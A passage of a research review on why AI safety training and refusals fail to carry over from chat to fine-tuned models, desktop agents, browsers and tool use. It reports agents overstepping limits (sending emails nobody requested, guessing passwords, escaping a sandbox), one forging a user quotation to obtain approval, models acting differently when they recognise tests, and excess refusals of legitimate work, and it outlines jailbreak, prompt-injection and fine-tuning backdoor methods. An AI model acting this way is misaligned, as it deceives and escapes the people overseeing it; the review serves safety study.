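Something the model learned from code affected how it behaved elsewhere, which complicates any simple claim that values fail to carry over to new settings. A lesson about values can spread widely, at least when the lesson is bad. Another explanation, which Guo and colleagues attribute to Giordani (2025), is that narrow training breaks safety by interfering with internal features that safe behaviour also relies on. On that account, the model is losing its old safety training, and the experiment is one more case of fragile safety. Both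 explanations could be partly right.

Tests for this kind of change can also give a broken model a high misalignment score. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), an image model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and the automated judge gave the answer 95 for misalignment. That looks more like a loss of skill than a change of values. After further training on harmless data, the model gave a judgemental answer that relied on stereotypes. This is closer to what the score should measure, but the answer got only 55.

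Good behaviour can also spread from a few examples. Guo and colleagues took models that 100 harmless examples had made unsafe and trained them on 10 safety examples, which cut harmful answers to 0% across the whole benchmark. Even after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting each answer with an apology, with no further training, cut one Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, which fits the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Scores on ordinary benchmarks mostly held steady after the repair, but those benchmarks don't measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

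Mixing safety examples into the customer's data has worked less reliably. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mix, the share of harmful requests that got answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to only about 20%. In one of the 7B models that Hsiung and colleagues trained, a 3% share of safety examples reduced harmful answers from 35.7% to 2.0% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, but only from 39.7% to 17.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

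### What providers screen and restrict

A provider can check the customer's data before training and the tuned model afterwards, and Microsoft does both in Azure. If it detects hateful, violent or self-harm content above a set severity in the training data, the training job fails and the customer gets a message naming the category. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

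Screening the data catches openly harmful examples more easily than harmless ones that weaken refusals. In 2023, OpenAI's screening let through all of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, although GPT-4 could recognize each one as harmful. A stricter screen might have stopped those, but it would not have flagged the harmless Alpaca dataset. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by one existing measure. It still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of the requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

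Testing the tuned model deals with this problem better, because it measures the result whatever the cause. OpenAI states on its *Safety checks* page that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini in 2025, the log showed that OpenAI evaluated the new model against its usage policies before making it available. On average, the tuned copies complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original, although tuning on the same datasets had made the open models less safe. Fraser and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the training, added a filter or done something else. When the tuned copies did comply, some of their answers were abusive in ways that the original's had not been.

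Such a test can still miss behaviour that a customer has deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to a secret phrase. Its answers received the worst harmfulness score for 63.3% of harmful requests containing the phrase, compared with 4.2% of those without it.

Safety checks can also block legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe even though its own moderation tool had flagged nothing in it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety tests with data that had passed before. Someone replied that the cause was a problem OpenAI had since fixed. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common such errors are.

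Some providers also limit which models customers can tune. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (November 2024) announced general access to fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, and described Bedrock as the only managed service for tuning Claude. OpenAI's guide lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning, and none of them is close to its current best models.

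OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it cut off customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, which will happen on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. OpenAI's notice gives no reason, so it is not evidence that safety was the motive. Anyone can still fine-tune models with public weights, without any of these checks.

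## What developers' tests and public incidents show about deployed products

A company that sells a model can test it inside its own products and switch each safeguard on or off, which outside researchers usually cannot do. Anthropic has published several such tests of its Claude models, covering chat, coding agents, web browsers and the graphical desktop, where a model reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard.

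### A pilot on a graphical desktop

Anthropic audits its models with the help of another AI model, the auditor, which plays the user, invents tools and their results, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, covers about 2,400 of these investigations. It also describes a small pilot outside the main audit, in which the auditor could give Claude a working desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The auditor could put its own files on the desktop beforehand.

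On the desktop, Claude went along with some kinds of misuse that it assisted far less often, or not at all, in text. In one case it put detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. In another it worked on the accounts of what appeared to be a violent gang. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI [graphical user interface] settings". The previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results.

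Writing instructions takes the same knowledge in a spreadsheet as in a chat window, so these cases look like a capability carrying over where a refusal did not. The pilot shows that these failures happen on the desktop, but not how much the desktop itself contributes. Anthropic gave no counts for the pilot, so "much rarer" could describe a large gap or a difference of a few transcripts. The auditor also improvises, so the wording of the desktop and chat requests was not matched. Wording affected refusals even in text alone, where Claude reliably refused direct requests for help making illegal drugs but occasionally complied when the auditor put the same request in technical terms.

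The same card reports refusal rates for another test, but that test has no chat version for comparison. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful tasks on a computer they could control through the screen or typed commands. The tasks involved surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse such as posting fake reviews. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 each refused about 88% of the tasks, so both still refused most harmful requests when they could control a computer.

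One system-level mitigation was also weaker on the desktop. Anthropic gave models desktop tasks that could not be completed as intended, to see whether they would ask the user what to do. Opus 4.6 often took unrequested steps. For example, when it could not find an email it was supposed to forward, it sometimes wrote and sent one itself. Changes to the system prompt reduced some of this behaviour in coding but not on the desktop, where Opus 4.6, unlike earlier models, continued even when the system prompt discouraged it.

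### Hidden instructions in code, on the desktop and in the browser

Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's tests show that improved resistance to these attacks did carry over across surfaces. An automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each goal. In coding environments, it achieved 17.5% of its goals against Opus 4.5 and none against Opus 4.6. On the desktop, its success rate fell from 28.6% to 7.1%. In a separate browser test with ten attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in 16.2% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 2.8% against Opus 4.6. These figures are for the models without extended reasoning or extra safeguards.

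Anthropic then had a stronger attacker built for the desktop, because the old one could no longer defeat Opus 4.5 when the model used extended reasoning. Given 200 attempts, the new attacker achieved 85.7% of its goals against both versions, which again ran without extended reasoning. Most of the difference between this result and the 0% for coding comes from the change of attacker rather than the move to the desktop.

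On a single attempt, the stronger attacker succeeded 35.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 20.0% against the newer Opus 4.6. Adding classifiers that flag suspicious content to the model lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 to 10.0%. With 200 attempts, the attacker achieved 64.3% of its goals even with the classifiers.

### Whether the desktop gap has closed

Anthropic later included desktop sessions in its main audit. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers about 4,100 investigations per model and has a separate score for misbehaviour on the desktop. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. The desktop and chat sessions use different scenarios, so the scores cannot show whether the gap between desktop and text has closed.

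The same card has results for harmful requests on three surfaces. The chat column shows the share of requests that did not get a harmful answer, and the other two show refusals. The coding tests used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its usual system prompt. None of the tests included the extra filters Anthropic uses in its products.

| Model | Chat requests handled safely | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
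|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% |

Each column uses different requests, so a lower number does not mean that the surface is less safe. But the models' rankings can be compared across columns, and they change. Opus 5 refused the most computer tasks and the fewest malicious coding requests, a pattern that could not be predicted from the chat results. The subject matter may explain part of this, since the coding requests are about cyberattacks and most of the computer tasks are not. Chance may also contribute, because Opus 5 refused only nine more of the 112 computer tasks than Mythos 5.1 did.

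The computer-task results show no steady improvement since February. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had refused about 88% of what appears to be the same set of tasks, which is within the range of the newer models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, the model was broadly comparable to Opus 5 on the standard chat evaluations, but in the tests of coding and computer use it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so it may have become less cautious about both kinds of request.

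While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of the desktop practice tasks reinforced bad habits. A few opened on a login screen without supplying a password and rewarded the model for guessing its way in. Anthropic then tested its models on other desktop tasks with login screens, and every released Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run. About half of the practice environments either rewarded shortcuts or made them possible, and Anthropic has removed these from future training runs until it can fix them. The findings show that training on a surface can make behaviour there worse, but they do not explain the pilot's results, because guessing a password is a different fault from helping a criminal.

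### The same model with and without a system prompt

When it released Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without one. The Fable 5.1 card gives the figures for Opus 5 and three other models. The test used harmful and harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
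|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Only the system prompt differs, so this is a clean comparison. The prompt eliminated 60% of Opus 5's harmful answers and 91% of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1 had the worst result of the four through the API but was nearly tied for the best on claude.ai. A tester who used only the website would therefore have missed a decline in the model's trained behaviour.

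The harmful answers varied in seriousness. Anthropic graded strictly, and Fable 5.1's extra failures mainly involved illegal drugs. The model typically refused the explicit request but then gave practical details as part of harm-reduction advice. Many of these answers discouraged drug use.

For Fable 5.1, the prompt increased wrongful refusals by only 0.34 points and reduced harmful answers by 4.86, a ratio of 0.07. By the break-even formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to blank images, if one in ten of these sensitive requests were harmful, the prompt would be worthwhile even if a harmful answer were no worse than a wrongful refusal. If only one in a thousand were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be about 70 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the prompt to be worthwhile.

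In longer conversations, the prompt helped most with suicide and self-harm, child safety and biological weapons. It made no clear difference in conversations about elections. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91% of the election conversations on both surfaces, while Sonnet 5 did so in 91% through the API and 87% on claude.ai, a difference within the margin of error.

A company that builds its own product on the API has to write its own safety instructions, and it does not get fixes that Anthropic makes in the claude.ai system prompt. Mythos 5, for example, handled conversations about suicide and self-harm less well in some respects than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai prompt, and it planned to correct the behaviour through training in later models.

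### One model with two sets of filters

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold its most capable model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has filters for subjects such as cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, available only to approved organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

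The cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1 works in two stages. A small detector checks the model's internal activations on every request and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the filter blocks them or lets them through based on both results. In most products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

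This filter keeps a capability from reaching most users. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working attack in 245 of 250 runs. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but the filter consistently triggers on tests like this one, so Fable 5.1 performs about as well on them as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic trained this filter with extra weight on long agent tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible. It thus built the mitigation for the surface where it expected the most harm, much as OpenAI did with its transcript filter for speech. Claude Code has also had its own mitigation, an automatic reminder to consider whether a file was malicious, which Opus 4.6 received when it read one. With this reminder and extra instructions in the system prompt, the model refused 99.6% of malicious requests and completed 95.6% of legitimate ones.

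Outside testers tried to get past Fable 5.1's filter in chat and agent tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 chat questions seeking harmful or dual-use information, and no working attacks in 24 tasks involving vulnerable code. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours on tasks that each required a working attack and never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers succeeded by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. The filter held up well in both settings, but there was no version trained on chat alone for comparison, so these tests cannot show whether the extra weight on agent tasks was the reason.

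Passing blocked requests to an older model can make a product more vulnerable to prompt injection. In a browser test, human attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 11% of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded roughly 17% of the time when Opus 4.8 was answering and under 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 was. The filter may have passed more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, which could explain part of the difference. None of the attacks succeeded when Anthropic's automatic checks on incoming content and outgoing actions were switched on.

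The older model also answers some requests that the newer one would have refused on its own. In Anthropic's audit, Fable 5.1 with its filters and substitutes scored slightly worse for misaligned behaviour than Mythos 5.1 without them. The score does not reflect that a harmful answer from a less capable model may do less damage. The filter thus reduces access to a dangerous skill but makes the product's refusals somewhat less consistent.

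Filters are easier to adjust than trained behaviour. At launch in June, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% by August 7. It still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the original blocks stopped work that Anthropic was willing to allow.

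### Grok's image restrictions

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Users could do this publicly by tagging Grok's account in a reply to a post, or privately in Grok's app and on its website.

On January 9, Grok's reply account on X began responding that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. The standalone app and website kept producing the same kind of image without a subscription. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. They found that the public account had largely stopped producing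 sexualized images, but the chatbot still made them for most requests, even when the reporters said the person had not consented.

The first restriction was an access rule and the second was a block on one account, and neither required the image model to learn anything. The reply account and the app offered the same capability, but X applied the mitigation to only one of them. The difference between them was therefore not a case of a refusal failing to carry over. Outsiders cannot rule out that the products ran different versions of the model, but the subscription rule is enough to explain the difference that appeared on January 9.

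Training the image model to refuse these edits would have given every product some protection. But the refusals could still have failed on some surfaces, as Claude's did on the desktop, so the products would still have needed the blocks.

### How often failures happen in real use

The Grok case does not show what share of image requests led to abuse, or whether the app was worse than the reply account. Replies on X are public, while only the user sees images made in an app unless someone shares them. Public complaints therefore reflect how visible a failure is as well as how common.

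Audits have the opposite problem, because they count every transcript but do not sample ordinary use. The auditor looks for misbehavior and can restart a conversation until it finds some. If a model misbehaves in 5% of such sessions, the rate among real users could be far lower. It could also be higher in some settings, because models may behave better when they recognize a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, and estimated that this modestly reduced the model's cooperation with misuse.

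Rates are more meaningful when they are measured over real use. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude, and its software flagged Fable 5.1 for getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. In one case, the model needed the user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. But the rate includes only what the software detected, and Anthropic's employees are unlikely to ask for the help a criminal would, so it is weak evidence of how often Fable 5.1 would assist with misuse on a customer's desktop.

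Monitoring and audits can also miss a failure. An outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox meant to keep the model away from files outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in the sandbox to read some of those files. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test.

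## Explanations from how safety training is done

Two explanations attribute the transfer gap to how developers train models to refuse. The first, mismatched generalization, is that a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The second, shallow alignment, is that a model that gets past the opening words of a response may carry on as if it had never had refusal training. Both could be true of the same model, but they predict failures in different places and call for different fixes.

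### Skills that refusal training did not cover

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed mismatched generalization to explain why some jailbreaks work. Their clearest test used Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 in pretraining, but developers are unlikely to have included such unnatural-looking requests in safety training. The researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled every answer by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the plain requests and to 34% when both request and answer were in Base64. For Claude v1.3, the rate rose from 0% to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, but 91% of its answers were unclear because it could not decode Base64.

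On this account, a model too weak to use an unfamiliar surface can do little harm there. The risk appears when the model learns to use the surface before anyone trains it to refuse harmful requests there. Larger models can use more surfaces, so scale alone will not close the gap between capabilities and safety and may widen it. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to filters too, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

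Unfamiliar input does not seem to fully explain the Base64 result. When the researchers encoded only the request, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three requests (9%), up from one without encoding, and Claude gave none. Most of the effect appeared only when the answer was in Base64 as well. An encoded answer cannot open with the usual words of refusal, which points towards shallow alignment.

Wei and colleagues identify competing objectives as a cause of failure separate from mismatched generalization. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, an attacker can tell the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. GPT-4 gave harmful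 answers to 22% of requests with this instruction, but to 6% when the required opening was "Hello!". These requests were in plain English chat, which refusal training covers best, so poor coverage does not explain the result.

More varied safety data should help with mismatched generalization but may do little about competing objectives. Agents probably have both problems. Refusal training may not have covered a particular tool, and a system prompt that encourages the model to use that tool adds a competing instruction.

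Claude v1.3 shows how narrow the effect of added training can be. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack in the study, including several that worked on GPT-4. It also refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other kind of attack succeeded.

Wei and colleagues could not see what safety data OpenAI and Anthropic had used, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports an experiment in which the safety data was known. Kumar and colleagues took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that had already been modified to stop refusing requests, and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the safe answer in each pair more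 likely and the unsafe one less likely. After standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test requests on subjects that were rare in the training data and 16.5% of those on other subjects. Coverage therefore seems to matter, although the rare subjects, such as malware, may also be harder to learn. All the requests were written chat, so the result supports the general principle more than its application to new surfaces.

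The same paper reports that when three sizes of Qwen3 were given the same standard training, the larger models ended up less safe. This fits the prediction that a more capable model needs broader safety training, but the evidence comes from one family of models and one training run for each size.

### Training across scaffolds

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by feeding it information, carrying out its tool calls and storing its notes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that safety training has to generalize across scaffolds as well as situations. A model whose training generalizes only across situations might refuse to help with fraud however the user describes it in chat, but still commit the fraud when a scaffold gives it a payment tool.

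The most common training methods compare two written answers to one short prompt. An agent's work differs in what the model receives, what it can do, how long the interaction lasts and how it processes information. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that is about to be replaced. A tester can tell the model this outright and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent might find the same fact in one email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, with nobody asking what it would do. It would then take many small steps that can each look harmless, adjusting to each result. Its scaffold may also prompt it to plan and give it a memory of earlier work.

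Developers train models to use tools, but according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, they usually do this to improve skill more than safety. If so, capability holds up better in agents partly because developers trained some of it on the new surface, so that part does not need to carry over from chat.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in one scaffold would help but might not be enough, since customers put models into scaffolds the developer has never seen. The most direct evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. This experiment isolates the effect of the training better than a comparison of finished products can.

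Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and leave open how large the difference usually is. Some of the evidence also shows that skills depend on the scaffold, with one scaffold raising a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that chat results describe an agent's safety, but it does not establish that moving a model from chat to an agent must weaken safety more than capability.

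### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B from before and after safety training, which they call the base and aligned models. At each position k in a response, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart their predictions are:

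**D_KL(aligned || base) at position k = Σ p_aligned(v) × ln(p_aligned(v) / p_base(v))**

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models receive the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the response. The divergence is zero if their predictions are identical. Qi and colleagues measured it over the tokens of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and found it was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

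In a hypothetical example, the next token can lead only towards refusing or helping. The models' context contains only the request at position 1, but by position 20 it also contains 19 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Position | Base model refuses | Aligned model refuses | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98% | 2.16 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0004 |

At position 1, the calculation is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), which gives 2.16. The aligned model looks very safe at this position because it starts to help only 2% of the time. But if it reaches position 20 without refusing, it behaves almost exactly like the base model. With a 0.2% chance of refusing at each token, it would generate another 100 tokens without refusing about 82% of the time.

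Ordinary safety training does little to change a model's predictions later in an answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so the training has little there to penalize.

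Pretraining also teaches the model how to finish a refusal. The aligned Llama 2 began 96% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training, and the Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. When they instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 went on to give harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

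Shallow alignment may also explain why customer fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the opening tokens. Six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also tests a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and constrains later ones much less. After this training on harmful examples, the model gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning on the same examples. After training on the harmless SAMSum data, the rate was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and the model's summaries scored nearly as well. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements, because protecting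 the opening tokens preserved the refusals. Llama 2 was less accurate on school maths problems with the constraint, scoring 37.4% compared with 41.7% without it.

### Why training barely reaches later tokens

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for the pattern. Language models write one token at a time, each based on the text so far, and they tend to continue in the direction already set, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. This tendency keeps an essay on topic and keeps a refusal going once it has begun.

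Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, standard training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.10 and a later word, such as "request" after "I cannot fulfill your", a probability of 0.99. The push is 90 times as large for the first word as for the later one, so training concentrates on the opening of the refusal.

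The formal version assumes that, after some position, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The sensitivity of its predictions to weight changes is then less than C√(2ε), where the constant C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. Lyu and colleagues show that tokens after that position therefore contribute little to the first training update. Each update leaves the later predictions nearly unchanged, so the next update also has little effect on them.

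The assumption is much stronger than Lyu and colleagues' measurements support. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, any prediction would satisfy the bound. The push at a token with that probability is also still 0.5, and a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones. Lyu and colleagues reasonably present the measurements as support for a softer version of the idea. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment, but the proof does not show that it accounts for most of it.

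Their experiments showed that inserted text can lead a model to produce harmful content even after its response opens with a refusal, a weakness that the opening words alone cannot explain. They started a response with a refusal, inserted a short piece of harmful text at a random point and had the model continue. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful content more than 75% of the time, and an insertion of only ten tokens could be enough.

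### Making refusals reach deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to teach Llama 2 to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They trained it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary harmless examples. When they then supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Attacks that add an optimized string of characters to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

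Lyu and colleagues compared this method with training on refusals that had harmful text inserted at different points, using the insertions that the model handled worst. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers after each kind of extra training. The harmful text was 25 or 100 tokens long.

| Extra training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inserted later, 25 tokens | Inserted later, 100 tokens |
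|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, so the kind of example matters. Training on harmful openings only partly protected the model against later insertions, while training on insertions protected it against harmful openings about as well as the older method did. Even within written chat, a mitigation worked best against the kind of failure its training had included, as mismatched generalization would predict.

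Kumar and colleagues reduced harmful answers without writing any recovery examples. They sorted their training pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer was already closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. On requests unlike the training data, harmful answers fell from 23.5% with standard training to 9.9%, and the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The models still refused almost no harmless requests.

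The paper measured depth by how much safety training reduced the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. The average reduction over positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, a factor of 2.7. But the total across all positions roughly tripled, so the training strengthened suppression throughout the answer rather than shifting it towards later tokens. The paper also emphasizes that the gains were largest on subjects that were rare in the training data, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. On other subjects it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both are reductions of about three-quarters, so the relative gap between the two groups barely narrowed.

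### Signs of harm later in a response

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal activations still indicate that an answer is harmful while the model continues it. They inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of its answers and recorded the activations at that point. Harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just after the user's request but became easier to separate as the answer went on. A simple classifier trained on these activations was more than 99.5% accurate across many models.

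The signal was clear only at the inserted marker. At the last ordinary token of the answer, harmful and harmless conversations became harder to separate as the answer got longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusal training ties the model's judgement of harm to the marker, because refusals normally start there. Part of the increase in clarity at the marker is unsurprising, since 500 tokens of a harmful answer contain more evidence of harm than the request alone.

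The marker can also restore refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the researchers reinserted the marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The method needs no retraining, so a provider could apply it at the system level by pausing generation at intervals to check whether the model would now refuse. By comparison, Gemma 2 9B refused 58% of one set of requests after 500 harmful tokens with recovery training like that of Qi and colleagues, and 0.4% without it.

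These results extend the evidence for shallow alignment beyond the two models in the original study. However, the tests involve writing part of the model's answer for it, which an ordinary chat user usually cannot do. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also caution that the evidence on early tokens comes from selected models and attacks. They say it does not show that all aligned models share this structure or that this structure explains every jailbreak.

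### Whether a tool call skips the refusal

In chat, a refusal usually starts with the first words of the answer. A tool call starts with a special marker or a function name, so a model can act without reaching the point where it would normally write "I cannot". Shallow alignment therefore suggests why refusals might fail when a model uses tools, but the link appears to be untested. Researchers could test it directly by measuring the divergence between a base model and its aligned version at the first tokens of harmful tool calls. They could also require the model to write a sentence before every call and check whether its refusals return.

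*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, which tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful AgentHarm requests under several conditions. A system prompt that described the model as an agent, without any tools, made little consistent difference to refusals. When the prompt also listed the tools but told the model to answer in conversation, refusals fell by 6 to 39 percentage points. Explicitly telling the models to act brought the total fall to between 16 and 84 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 94% of the requests in chat and 10% when told to use the tools.

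The experiment shows that the mere presence of tools matters, but not whether the loss of the usual opening words is the reason. The fall would count against shallow alignment if the models had simply answered in words, because they could still have opened with a refusal. But the researchers scored the conditions with tools by looking for calls to the tools each harmful task needed, so the fall means that models called those tools even though the prompt had told them to reply in words. If they began with the call, they skipped the usual opening, and shallow alignment could explain the fall.

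Shallow alignment has a harder time explaining models that refuse and act in the same run. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful retrieval calls in their test. If the refusal came after the call, the result is consistent with shallow alignment, because the model may start a new response once the tool returns its result. That would also fit GPT-5's tendency to refuse partway through a task. But in the healthcare example from Gupta and colleagues, Gemma declined in writing and called the record tool in the same turn. If the refusal came first, opening with it did not prevent the call.

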